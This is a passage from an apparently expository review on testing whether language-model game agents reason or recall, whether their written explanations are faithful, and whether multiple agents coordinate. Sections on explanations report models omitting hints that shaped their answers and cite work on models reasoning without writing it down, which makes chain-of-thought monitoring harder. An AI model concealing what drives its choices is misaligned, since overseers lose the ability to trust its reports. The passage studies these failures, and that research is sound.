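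The check can also prevent an unfair judgment of a model. In another task, models had to predict the output of short programs in an invented version of Python that numbers list positions from 1 instead of 0. GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped from 54.0 to 10.6 percent, but it also dropped from 94.1 to 25.9 percent on the check, which involved only very simple programs. GPT-3.5 had apparently not grasped the new convention, so its failure on the main task is weak evidence of whether it could reason with that convention.

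As a check in the X-and-Y battle, the experimenter might ask the agent how much health Y has after one round of fire, and how much damage a wounded Y deals. If the agent answers correctly and still attacks X first when Y deals 12 damage, it hasn't simply overlooked the numbers. The experimenter should ask these questions in a separate session, since they might prompt the agent to do a calculation it wouldn't otherwise do.

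A model that passes the check can still miscalculate over several rounds. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changed tasks may simply be harder. For example, a musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may recall the note in the usual key and then convert it, which takes an extra step.

Difficulty is easier to control in the X-and-Y battle, because the calculation is equally long whether Y deals 12 damage or 3. An agent that struggles with the arithmetic should make mistakes in both versions, while one that always attacks the weakest enemy will be right in one and wrong in the other. Mistakes in this test can therefore help distinguish the two agents, which a wrong sum in base 9 often can't.

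Wu and colleagues saw this type of mistake when they asked GPT-4 to write code that draws objects upside down. GPT-4 often drew a house the usual way up, even though it had applied the instruction correctly to a line, moving it from the top of the picture to the bottom.

"Reasoning or Reciting?" doesn't treat reasoning and reciting as mutually exclusive. GPT-4 did better in base 16, which programmers use, than in base 9, and this suggests some reliance on familiar examples. But after seeing 16 worked examples, it got 88.4 percent of the sums in base 9 right, so its first score understated what it could do. The paper also suggests that people would do worse under unfamiliar rules if they had little time. An agent should therefore have enough time to think before giving its orders, or the test may measure speed instead.

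### Chess positions that nobody has seen

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, kept the rules the same and varied how familiar the position was. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- *familiar* positions, which had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players
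- *scrambled* positions, reached by playing ten random legal moves on each side and absent from the database
- *random* positions, with the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The models received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move. A chess engine then rated the moves. These are the shares of illegal moves from two of the newer models, at their lowest reasoning settings:

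| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Scrambled | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 also made illegal moves in at least 70 percent of the random positions when they did little or no reasoning. Pleiss and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence of a failure to generalize, because a bishop moves the same way on every board. A model that had fully learned the rules shouldn't break them more often in odd-looking positions.

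Nearly half of Claude's illegal moves across the three kinds of position were notation errors. The researchers counted a move as illegal if it wasn't in a valid format, which happened in 14.4 percent of Claude's answers. Notation can't explain the overall result, though, because Gemini hardly ever made these errors and showed the same pattern.

The quality of the legal moves fell too, but that is harder to interpret because random positions also differ from familiar ones in other ways, such as which pieces are on the board and how many are under attack. Pleiss and colleagues adjusted for this by comparing the models with a player that picks legal moves at random, and they acknowledge that the adjustment is only partial. They also had no human players for comparison. A grandmaster might find the random positions difficult too, but would presumably still make legal moves.

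More reasoning helped everywhere. When GPT-5 used moderate instead of minimal reasoning, the average value it lost per move fell by 77 percent in familiar positions and 65 percent in random ones. Pleiss and colleagues note that the relative gap between the two widened, and they suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it already remembers. This seems too pessimistic, because the random positions offered very little to remember, yet GPT-5's losses fell most there in absolute terms. More likely, GPT-5 could work things out to some extent but did so much less reliably when the position was unfamiliar.

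If the same holds for battle games, an agent might choose targets well among Marines and Zerglings but poorly among invented units, even with all their statistics in the prompt. Results would also depend on the reasoning setting, since a model that relies purely on habit at the lowest setting might reason about its targets at a higher one.

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, shows why good play is weak evidence of understanding. He trained a language model, KinGPT, only on chess positions paired with the best move. KinGPT has 25 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), while ChessGPT, which others had trained on a wide range of chess text, has 3 billion. On 600 positions from checkmate puzzles, KinGPT found a correct move 84.6 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent for the better version of ChessGPT. On puzzles of 20 kinds, KinGPT scored 70.3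 percent and C1-4B, a newer 4-billion-parameter model, scored 53.6 percent, though on different samples of puzzles.

Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models. His results show that a model can get such scores without being able to explain a move or do anything except solve puzzles, but they don't show that the larger models got theirs the same way. "Memorization" isn't quite the right word for KinGPT, because Tang had removed the test positions from its training puzzles and what it learned still carried over to new ones.

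It is less clear how far this would carry over to other chess positions. A version that Tang trained on ordinary games instead of puzzles found the right move only 2.2 percent of the time. But it had seen about 55,000 positions instead of 13 million, so the kind of position may not have been the main problem.

An agent that chooses good targets in standard StarCraft battles could be like KinGPT. It could have learned which enemies to shoot in a certain type of battle and handle new battles of that type well, but be unable to cope with a change in the rules.

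### Games invented for the test

Language models can do more than repeat known solutions, despite what these chess results might suggest. Models have since produced new mathematics, including proofs that resolved problems open for decades. But a model that can prove a new theorem might still choose its targets in a battle by recalling human play, so each tactic needs its own test.

Inventing new games limits recall more directly. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, built a program that generates two-player betting games with hidden cards. In one of them, each player holds three cards from an eight-card deck and can peek at an opponent's card, but may have to pay a chip for doing so. At the end, players lose three points for each King in their hands. A model reads the rulebook, and on each turn it receives a record of what it has observed so far and a list of legal actions.

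Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated perfect play for 27 of the games and had ten models play against it. The five strongest models roughly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. The share of the strongest models' decisions that were as good as any available fell from 98 percent on the easiest third of the games to 93 percent on the hardest third. Only two games in the hardest third were small enough to score, however.

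A model can break even against a perfect player without playing perfectly, because in these games any move that a perfect player would sometimes make breaks even. A good player has to vary such moves to stay unpredictable, but the strongest model almost always gave the same answer to the same situation. Still, models can't break even by picking moves at random, as the weaker models' losses show, and nobody had published solutions to these games for them to recall.

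The models could still draw on general knowledge from poker and similar games. Shadarevian and colleagues say that a model cannot have memorised the solution to a new game but can still transfer what it knows about strategy, and that this transfer is what they want to measure. Their results are therefore good evidence that the models did not recall a memorised solution, but weaker evidence that they did not apply familiar rules of thumb that work in most betting games.

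One experiment by Shadarevian and colleagues separates reasoning from recall better. Models played fixed programs on identical deals, with and without a description of the program's strategy. They won an average of 0.72 more chips per game with the description. For five games, the researchers also calculated the best possible reply to each program and scored the models from 0 for the worst reply to 1 for the best.

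| Model | Strategy hidden | Strategy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

(Scores slightly above 1 are due to sampling error.) The cards and the rules were the same in both conditions. The two stronger models changed their play to suit what they learned about the opponent, and played almost optimally. A fixed rule of thumb for betting games wouldn't produce that change. Llama, the weakest model in the tournament, shows no such effect, although its scores are imprecise.

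These results look much better for language models than the chess results, and newer models probably aren't the only reason. In the chess study, a model had to keep track of a strange board from a line of text and produce a legal move, whereas in the card games it picked from a list. Pleiss and colleagues suggest giving models the full list of legal moves, which would separate following the rules from choosing well. Battle agents are closer to the card players, since the scaffold usually tells them which enemies they can attack. If one fails the X-and-Y test, losing track of the board is unlikely to be the reason.

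### A change in how long the game lasts

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to argue that the models' strategic reasoning is real. In each round, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but over many rounds, a player who defects may lose the other's cooperation.

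The language models played against each other and against ten classic strategies, such as Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's last move. The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round and told the models what it was.

The best choice depends on this chance. Suppose the opponent is Grim Trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. If the chance of ending is 25 percent, a player who always cooperates can expect 12 points and one who always defects can expect 8. If the chance is 75 percent, cooperating earns 4 points and defecting earns about 5.3. Here is how often the newer models in the main experiment cooperated:

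| Chance of ending | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Unlike GPT-4o mini's choices, Gemini's changed with the consequences. In the tournament with a 75 percent chance of ending, where successful strategies gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them, GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third of five phases. In one of its printed explanations, it mentions the 75 percent chance and then cooperates to build trust, so it probably hadn't overlooked the number.

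Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that Gemini must have been reasoning, partly because the published literature had no guidance on how to play against other language models. They also rely on the models' written explanations. The change in Gemini's play is better evidence, because a recalled habit of always cooperating, or always playing Tit for Tat, can't explain it.

But Gemini could have recalled "cooperate in long games and defect in short ones", one of the best-known lessons of game theory, and matched it to the number in the prompt. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, with small models that are now old. The drop from 77 to 2 percent is unlikely to be luck because each tournament contained many matches, but the exact rates might well differ in another run.

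Changing the points would make the test stronger. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator is 3.5 instead of 5, and the chance of ending is still 75 percent, then always cooperating with Grim Trigger earns 4 points and always defecting earns about 3.8. Cooperation is slightly better, even though the game is just as short. A model that had only learned to defect in short games would still defect, while a model that compared the two totals would cooperate if it knew it was facing Grim Trigger.

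## Do the model's stated reasons explain its choice of target?

Unlike a script or a trained network, a language-model agent can write out why it chose a target, and researchers often quote these explanations as evidence of strategy. For example, AVA explained its attack on an undamaged Marine by citing "low health (45/45)" and "our Focus Fire strategy". Focus fire doesn't explain the choice, because the tactic requires units to share a target but doesn't specify which one.

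### A Marine at full health

The explanation may be wrong. Players usually write that a good target has "low health", so the model could have chosen the Marine for some other reason, or for no particular reason, and added the usual phrase. Ma and colleagues use "low-health" elsewhere for badly damaged units, such as the Viking in the mixed-unit battle.

A more charitable reading is that the model meant the Marine's low maximum health. Leaving armour aside, an enemy with 45 health left takes the same number of shots to kill whether it started with 45 or 125. In AVA's mixed-unit battle, the Marine has the lowest maximum health of the eight enemies, so it would be the quickest to kill if all were undamaged. In a battle against three Marines, "low health" would make no sense as a reason to choose one undamaged Marine over another, since each has 45.

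The explanation is sensible on the charitable reading, but the Marine's health may not have influenced the choice. An experimenter could test this by rerunning the mixed-unit battle with the Marine's health raised to 200, more than any other enemy has. The experimenter should change the health in the game itself so that the screenshot and the written description agree.

| Target after the change | Reason the model gives | Likely explanation |
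|---|---|---|
| The Marine | "Low health" | The phrase doesn't depend on the number |
| The Marine | Something else | Low health wasn't necessary for the choice |
| Another enemy | "Low health", now about that enemy | Health affected the choice |

One run wouldn't be enough, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what led to the choice, whereas a plausible explanation only has to make sense to the reader. For example, a player might always attack the leftmost enemy but say he attacks the most dangerous one. When the leftmost enemy is also the most dangerous, his explanation is plausible but not faithful.

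An explanation can be faithful without describing any reasoning about the battle. If a model simply recalled the tactic, "I focused my fire because guides recommend it" would be a faithful explanation. Guides also explain why the tactic works, so a model can recall a correct reason along with the tactic.

Whether the model writes its explanation before or after its choice also matters. A model produces text piece by piece, and what it has already written can influence what comes next. Reasoning models are trained to use this by writing a long chain of thought before they answer. A reason written after the answer can't have caused it. If AVA's priority analysis names each target before giving the reason, the reason could still affect later orders, but it can't have caused the model to list that target.

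### How to test an explanation

The earlier battle against enemies X and Y is a simple illustration of the tests. X has less health, but the team does better to attack Y first because Y deals much more damage. Suppose an agent attacks Y and explains that Y deals 12 damage per round.

An experimenter can test an explanation by changing the fact it cites. If Y's damage drops to 3, the best first target becomes X, so an agent that was weighing damage should switch. The experimenter should also change things the explanation doesn't mention, such as the order in which the prompt lists the enemies. If that changes the target but the agent still cites damage, its explanation has left out something important. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, includes interventions among three types of test for whether people can follow a model's decisions through its reasoning.

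Another approach is to change the model's written reasoning but not the battle. Suppose the model has correctly written that its team will take 24 damage if it kills X first and 16 if it kills Y first. The experimenter swaps the two totals and lets the model continue. If it attacks X, the written totals influenced its choice. If it still attacks Y, it may have ignored the totals or noticed the mistake. The experimenter can also ask for an order without any written reasoning. If the model still picks Y, it didn't need the text to make its choice, though the text may still have been accurate, just as people who see an answer at once can often explain it correctly afterwards.

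The stated plan can be compared with the orders without any intervention. If the plan is for every unit to attack the same Marine, the experimenter can count how often they all do. A mismatch shows that the plan didn't determine the orders, but a match is weaker evidence that it did, because the agent could have settled on the target first and written a plan to fit.

Finally, a good explanation should help someone predict what the agent will do next. To test this, the experimenter shows the explanation to a reader, asks which enemy the agent will attack in several altered battles, and checks whether the reader predicts better than someone who hasn't seen it. An explanation can make the agent's choice look simpler than it was. For example, an agent might write that it attacks the most dangerous enemy first, but switch to Y only when Y's damage rises above 4, as an agent that compares the totals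 would.

### What models leave out

Several studies have tested models' explanations by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, acknowledged such hints only 39 percent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8 percent for the same model in a later experiment.

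*Lie to Me* suggests three reasons for the gap: its hints were more explicit, its judge accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgment, and the model may have changed between the studies. So R1 has no single rate of faithful explanation. But even at the higher rate, R1 did not mention the hint for about one in four of the influenced answers.

In a battle game, the hint might be a line of retrieved advice. An agent could follow that advice but explain its target only by health and damage, and a reader would then think the agent had worked out the tactic itself. AVA's explanation is better in this respect because it mentions "our Focus Fire strategy", a plan that was in the model's input.

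The stated reasons of non-reasoning models probably deserve less trust than R1's. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention the cues that influence them significantly more often than other models do, across different types of cue. AVA's main results came from GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models.

A different problem with newer models is that they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined this ability and how well models can control the content of their written reasoning. Models that are better at predicting text before any further training are also better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and some architecture changes increase this ability further. Reinforcement learning and training on text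 from other models can increase control over the written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through what they write.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with text prediction. The post also mentions that GPT-6 Astra, the planner in JEV-Star, is reportedly a looped transformer. Such a model passes its data through the same layers several times, which lets it do more computation before it writes anything.

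The X-and-Y battle takes only a few small sums, and a current model may well do them before it starts writing. Its chain of thought could then be correct without having produced the choice. For the same reason, a stock phrase such as "low health" doesn't prove that the model did no calculation. Tests that edit or remove the reasoning would be more informative in larger battles, where the model can't work out the best target without writing.

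### Better explanations and worse play

Poker is useful for comparing explanations with choices because programs called solvers can calculate near-optimal play. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), language models played Leduc Hold'em, a very small version of poker, and Limit Texas Hold'em. A separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, then scored samples of their reasoning from 0 to 2 on whether the reasoning used game theory rather than rules of thumb, whether it was factually correct, and whether the action matched the reasoning.

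All five models tested sometimes acted against their own reasoning. Their average scores for how well actions matched reasoning ranged from 1.53 to 1.88, based on 20 samples per model. In one case, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned correctly that a three and a ten made a weak hand and that it should fold, but then it raised, so its stated reasoning doesn't explain the raise. In other cases, the reasoning was factually wrong. GPT-4o's reasoning favored folding a king and a ten as a weak hand, although it had about a 60 percent chance of winning.

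Dai and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason more like a professional. It first imitated about 5,000 examples that paired a solver's moves with explanations from a language model. After that, one version practised against itself and received a reward only for the result of each game. Another received feedback on every move, based on a solver's calculations. These are the results in Leduc Hold'em:

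| | Before training | Rewarded for results | Feedback on every move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of game theory (0–2) | 0.95 | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| Factual accuracy (0–2) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| Match between reasoning and action (0–2) | 1.68 | 1.66 | 1.86 |
| Average chips won against four poker programs | −73.0 | −111.6 | −44.8 |

The two trained versions scored almost the same for game theory, but one played worse than the original model and the other played better. Each match-up lasted only 100 games, so luck may explain some of the difference. Still, the version rewarded for results lost more chips than the original against all four programs.

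The large rise in the game-theory score isn't surprising, since Dai and colleagues filtered the training examples by the same three measures. The model learned to write text that scores well on them. A StarCraft agent trained on expert commentary would probably improve its explanations in the same way, whether or not its targeting improved.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training could also make explanations less reliable. Reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes does not particularly encourage readable reasoning. Training that directly rewards reasoning for looking good may make it less faithful.

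Dai and colleagues had more success with ToolPoker, a version that let the model consult a solver. It won an average of 6.8 chips in Leduc against the same four programs, and its reasoning scored close to 2 on all three measures. The solver supplied the recommended moves and figures such as the chance of winning. The model's reasoning includes its request to the solver, without which the rest would look like the model's own analysis.

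### Notes about opponents

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) have more confidence in what poker agents write. In each session, three copies of Claude Sonnet played up to 100 hands of Texas Hold'em against one another. In half the sessions, the agents could keep notes between hands. One agent noted that an opponent named Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn" (the fourth shared card). It later kept raising with a nine and a six, a poor hand, until its opponent folded.

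Lin and Hou rated the notes on a scale from 0 (nothing about specific opponents) to 5 (notes on what an opponent thinks of the agent). Sessions with notes averaged about 3 on their main measure, and all ten sessions without notes scored 0. They conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for agents to model their opponents in this way, and that the behaviour emerged without explicit training or prompting.

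The zeros don't support that conclusion. The ratings came from the agents' memory files, and the agents without memory were told not to create any files, so they had nowhere to record an opponent model that the researchers could rate. An agent might have worked out during a hand that Doyle folds too often and still scored 0. Lin and Hou acknowledge the difference in instructions and suggest a control in which agents reflect on their opponents but can't keep the results.

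"Without prompting" is also too strong. In half the sessions with notes, the agents received no advice on poker strategy, but their instructions were to play and to track their opponents, so one would expect them to write notes about opponents.

The agents' actions are better evidence, because the researchers could measure them in every session. Agents with notes and strategy advice followed a simple, cautious chart for opening bets 67 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for agents with only the advice. Keeping notes therefore seems to have changed how they played. Lin and Hou interpret the departures from the chart as attempts to exploit particular opponents. But the chart is much too cautious for a three-player game, as they point out, so some departures may simply have been better poker. Keeping notes could also have made the agents bolder in general without giving them any useful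 information about Doyle.

Other results don't establish that the notes were accurate or that they guided play:

- Of 56 descriptions of opponents, 55.4 percent matched how the opponent actually differed from the rest of the table. This is too close to half to rule out chance (p = 0.50). Stronger descriptions did tend to go with opponents who differed more, with a correlation of 0.36.
- After an agent first described an opponent, its play against that opponent changed about twice as much as play did at arbitrary points in sessions without notes (0.51 against 0.27). A separate significance test gave p = 0.26.

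The second comparison may be partly an artefact. Agents typically wrote their first descriptions within seven hands, so there was very little earlier play to measure. An agent's betting rate over five hands can be far from its usual rate by luck alone, so its play would appear to change even if the description had no effect. The other sessions would show smaller changes unless their arbitrary points came equally early.

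Lin and Hou don't report editing the notes between hands, which would have tested directly whether the agent relied on them. If "Doyle folds to aggression" became "Doyle never folds", an agent that relied on its notes should bluff Doyle less often. Swapping two opponents' names would also work, and would leave the length and style of the notes unchanged.

A second model, GPT-4o, mostly agreed with Claude's ratings of the notes. That supports the claim that the notes contain if-then predictions and plans, but not that the agents used them. All the players were also copies of the same model, so opponents may have had few lasting differences for the notes to record.

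### A dagger and a longbow

*Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?* (Delafuente, Honraopatil and Martin, 2025) compared a reasoning model with an ordinary one on decisions from real games. Both had 8 billion parameters and were based on LLaMA 3.1. For each of 4,071 game states, the models had to write a command for Avrae, a program that rolls dice and tracks fights in online games. The researchers tried five versions of the prompt.

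They mainly measured whether a command referred to things that existed, such as a spell the character knew and a target in the fight.

| Prompt | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| One attack example | 55% | 45% |
| Attack and spell instructions, with examples | 87% | 72% |
| The same, without "reason step by step" | 92% | 74% |
| Attack and spell instructions, no examples | 87% | 74% |
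| Attack instructions only, no examples | 62% | 48% |

The ordinary model did better than the reasoning model with every prompt, and best when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning. But the measure only checks whether commands are valid, so a command to attack the healthiest enemy with the weakest weapon would pass. When Delafuente and colleagues compared the commands with what the players had actually typed, they found little overlap for either model, and neither was clearly closer. They had expected this, since a player usually has many reasonable options. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning didn't help two small models write valid commands, but not which model chose better targets or whether a larger reasoning model would do better.

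One of the reasoning model's explanations is more useful here than the scores. The character was a witch with 8 of her 38 health left, a dagger and a long list of spells. The human player cast a spell. The model noted that the example in its prompt used a longbow, suggested that the witch might therefore want to attack too, and chose the dagger. It targeted a character called Hylga "as she's injured". Without the reference to the longbow, this would look like an ordinary decision to attack a wounded enemy.

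A later prompt happened to test that explanation, because it had no longbow example but still described only the format for attacks. Given the same witch, the model again wrote an attack command, this time naming a spell, Aid, as the weapon. Perhaps the model was following the only command format it had, and the longbow example was only part of the reason. This is a single case, but it shows how an explanation can include a real influence on a choice and still be incomplete.

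### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for reasons that a model doesn't write down. As a model processes text, it produces numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from those numbers, such as which enemy the model is about to attack. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) discusses probes for models that reason entirely in activations, and methods that translate intermediate activations into words. According to the paper, it is unclear whether these methods can replace readable reasoning.

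An experimenter could give a model thousands of battles like the one with X and Y, and record its activations just before it starts to write. If a probe can reliably predict the final target from those activations, the model had probably settled on it, or was at least leaning towards it, before it gave any reasons. The experimenter could train another probe to predict the difference in total damage between killing X first and killing Y first, which is the comparison that matters. The battles would have to vary the health and damage of both enemies, because if only Y's damage changed, the probe could predict the difference from that one number, even if the model had never compared the totals.

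A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, the experimenter would alter the activations so that they represent a different comparison, and check whether the target changes. If the target changed as predicted, this would be good evidence for a reasoned choice, even if the model's only written explanation was "low health".

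The battle-game studies described so far examined prompts, orders and results rather than activations. Outside researchers couldn't have examined GPT-4o's activations because OpenAI hasn't released its weights. But Ma and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model that runs on a single high-end graphics processor. It won 90 percent of its battles in a scenario designed around choosing targets, so it would be a good first model to examine.

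## When several agents pick the same target, are they coordinating?

When three of AVA's Marines shoot the same enemy, they are carrying out one agent's plan, so their focus fire isn't coordination between agents.

The question arises only when several agents each make their own decisions. Sometimes they are copies of one model acting separately, as in JEV-Star. In other systems, the agents exchange messages and may run on different models.

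Several agents may pick the same target simply because of a common cause, such as a shared habit or cue. They are coordinating only if each agent's choice depends on what the others are doing or on what it expects them to do.

### How often agents agree anyway

If three agents each pick one of three enemies at random, the second and third each have a one in three chance of matching the first, so all three agree about 11 percent of the time (1/3 × 1/3).

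Now suppose each of the three agents independently picks the weakest enemy with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. All three agents pick the same target with probability 0.8³ + 0.1³ + 0.1³, or about 51 percent, even though they have no contact with one another. A stronger habit of picking the weakest enemy raises this probability.

| Chance that each agent picks the weakest enemy | All three agree |
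|---|---|
| 33% (random choice) | 11% |
| 60% | 23% |
| 80% | 51% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 95% | 86% |

An observer who compared 51 percent agreement with 11 percent would wrongly conclude that the agents were coordinating. The right comparison is with how often the same agents would agree if each chose alone in the same battle.

The comparison has to use the same battle because averages over many battles can mislead. Suppose the weakest enemy is on the left, in the middle and on the right equally often, and two independent agents each attack it 80 percent of the time and each of the other two enemies 10 percent of the time. The agents will pick the same target 66 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) because they both see the same health bars. But averaged over many battles, each agent attacks each position a third of the time, and calculating the expected match rate from those averages gives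 only 33 percent.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one agent's choice reduces uncertainty about the other's. In this example, it is 0.32 bits across all the battles. Once we know which enemy is weakest, knowing one agent's choice no longer helps us predict the other's, so the mutual information given the weakest enemy, called conditional mutual information, is zero.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, applied it to agents trained by reinforcement learning. They measured how much two agents' simultaneous actions depend on each other beyond what both agents' current observations explain:

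I(action of i ; action of j | observations of i and j)

They then compared the result with data in which they had shuffled each agent's actions. Twelve of their scenarios came from SMAX, a StarCraft-like simulator with versions of the SMAC battles. They found this kind of dependence in four of the nine battles based on the original SMAC and in none of the three based on SMACv2.

This is surprising at first, because *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) describes SMAC as emphasising focus fire by agents acting at the same moment. A possible explanation is that every agent shoots the wounded enemy it can see. Their fire would then converge, but the dependence between their actions would disappear once we account for what they see. We can't confirm this, because the SMAX study didn't count shared targets.

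The finding of "none" is more reliable than the finding of "four", because a battle counted as positive if any agent, under any of the training methods, scored above the average of the shuffled data, and noise alone can cause that fairly often. The measure also accounts only for current observations, so two agents that both keep shooting at their previous target could look coupled even if neither is responding to the other.

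A second measure is how much one agent's past improves predictions of another agent's next action, compared with using only the other agent's own past. It was positive in six of the nine older battles and two of the three newer ones. This is consistent with agents adjusting to their teammates over time, but Tessera and colleagues caution that their measures show statistical dependence rather than causation.

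### Copies agree easily and split up badly

Agents can also coordinate without seeing or hearing one another if each tries to guess what the others will choose. Two people who have to meet in Paris but haven't agreed on a place may both go to the Eiffel Tower. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious choices focal points. The weakest enemy on the screen could be a focal point for agents choosing a target.

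Two agents may choose the Eiffel Tower because each expects the other to choose it, or because it is the first thing either thinks of, and the choice alone doesn't show which. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations with three versions of the same open-ended question, such as naming a city. One rewarded any valid answer, one rewarded matching a second player, and one rewarded differing from that player. Agreement in the first version measures shared habit, and the change in agreement in the other two measures the response to the incentive.

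All 16 language models matched their own copies more often than people matched each other, even when they had no reason to match. The models did respond to incentives. When rewarded for matching, copies agreed 72 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people. When rewarded for differing, copies still agreed 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people. The models often wrote down a sound strategy for differing, such as choosing something obscure, but then chose the same obscure thing as their copies.

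This suggests that copies of a model would find focus fire easy and avoiding overkill hard. In the earlier battle, three shooters deal 10 damage each and every enemy has 20 health, so the best first volley puts two shots into one enemy and one into another. Identical copies with identical information can't agree on who shoots which enemy. Their best option is for each to toss a coin between the same two enemies, which gives the right split in six of the eight possible outcomes, or 75 percent of the time. If they all reason their way to the same enemy, one of the three shots is wasted.

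*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) notes that agents sharing a limited resource can safely use the same random policy as long as they draw independently. Problems arise when they reason alike about a shared history, because their choices then become correlated.

Shooters in different positions can solve the problem by each taking the nearest enemy. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with a bargaining game in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. Two players on a board each decide, without talking, who should get each of several disks, and both receive a penalty for any disk they disagree about. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did about as well as a simple strategy that gives every disk to the closer player.

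The same study compared more than 20 models with people on multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment in Amsterdam and Nottingham. It used a coordination index, the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer:

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1)

where n is the number of players and mⱼ is the number who chose option j. If eight of ten agents attack the weakest enemy and the other two each attack a different one, the index is 8 × 7 / (10 × 9), or 62 percent. Multiplying by the number of options, here three, gives 1.9, where random choice would give about 1.

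When told only to pick an answer, models agreed more than people did, but their advantage shrank when both were told to coordinate. Models stayed competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Much of the models' agreement was therefore there before they had any reason to seek it. Aharon and colleagues report less favorable results for models than Ballestero and colleagues do, probably in part because Aharon and colleagues' main comparison pools several models, while the 72 percent figure is for copies of the same one.

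More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long analysis and then chose the first option in the list, even though the order was random. In a battle game, this habit could produce perfect focus fire if every copy of the model received the same list of enemies in the same order. Experimenters should therefore shuffle the list separately for each agent. If the agents then stop choosing the same target, their agreement came from the order of the list.

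### Riedl's guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for coordination in a game where a group does worse if its agents all act alike. Ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

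Suppose ten agents each guess a number, and their guesses must add up to 55. If everyone guesses 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If everyone then guesses 6, the total is 60, which is too high. Agents that all react the same way will alternate between these guesses forever. They can succeed if five guess 5 and five guess 6, but nobody can tell them who should guess which number.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended a binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second added a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

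#### Splitting up the information

The analysis first subtracts an equal share of the target from every guess. With a target of 55, the equal share is 5.5, so a guess of 5 becomes −0.5. The analysis then sorts these values into a lower and an upper half, and uses time-delayed mutual information to measure how well the values in one round predict those in the next.

For each pair of agents, Riedl splits this prediction into four parts:

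I(i and j now ; i and j next round) = unique to i + unique to j + redundant + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either agent alone. Synergistic information is available only from both together.

Two shooters can illustrate the difference. Each fires at the left or the right enemy, and it takes two hits to kill either one. If both shooters always fire at the weaker enemy, seeing where one aims tells us which enemy will die. Seeing the other's aim adds nothing, so the information is redundant. If each shooter instead chooses at random, an enemy dies this volley only if both choose the same one. Knowing one shooter's target leaves the odds of a kill at fifty-fifty, but knowing both targets tells us whether an enemy will die, so there is one bit of synergy.

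Riedl also tested the group as a whole, checking whether its total error predicts its own next value better than the individual agents do when their separate predictive power is added up. Another test measured how well any three agents' guesses predict the group's next error, and whether all three do so better than the best pair among them.

#### Controls and results

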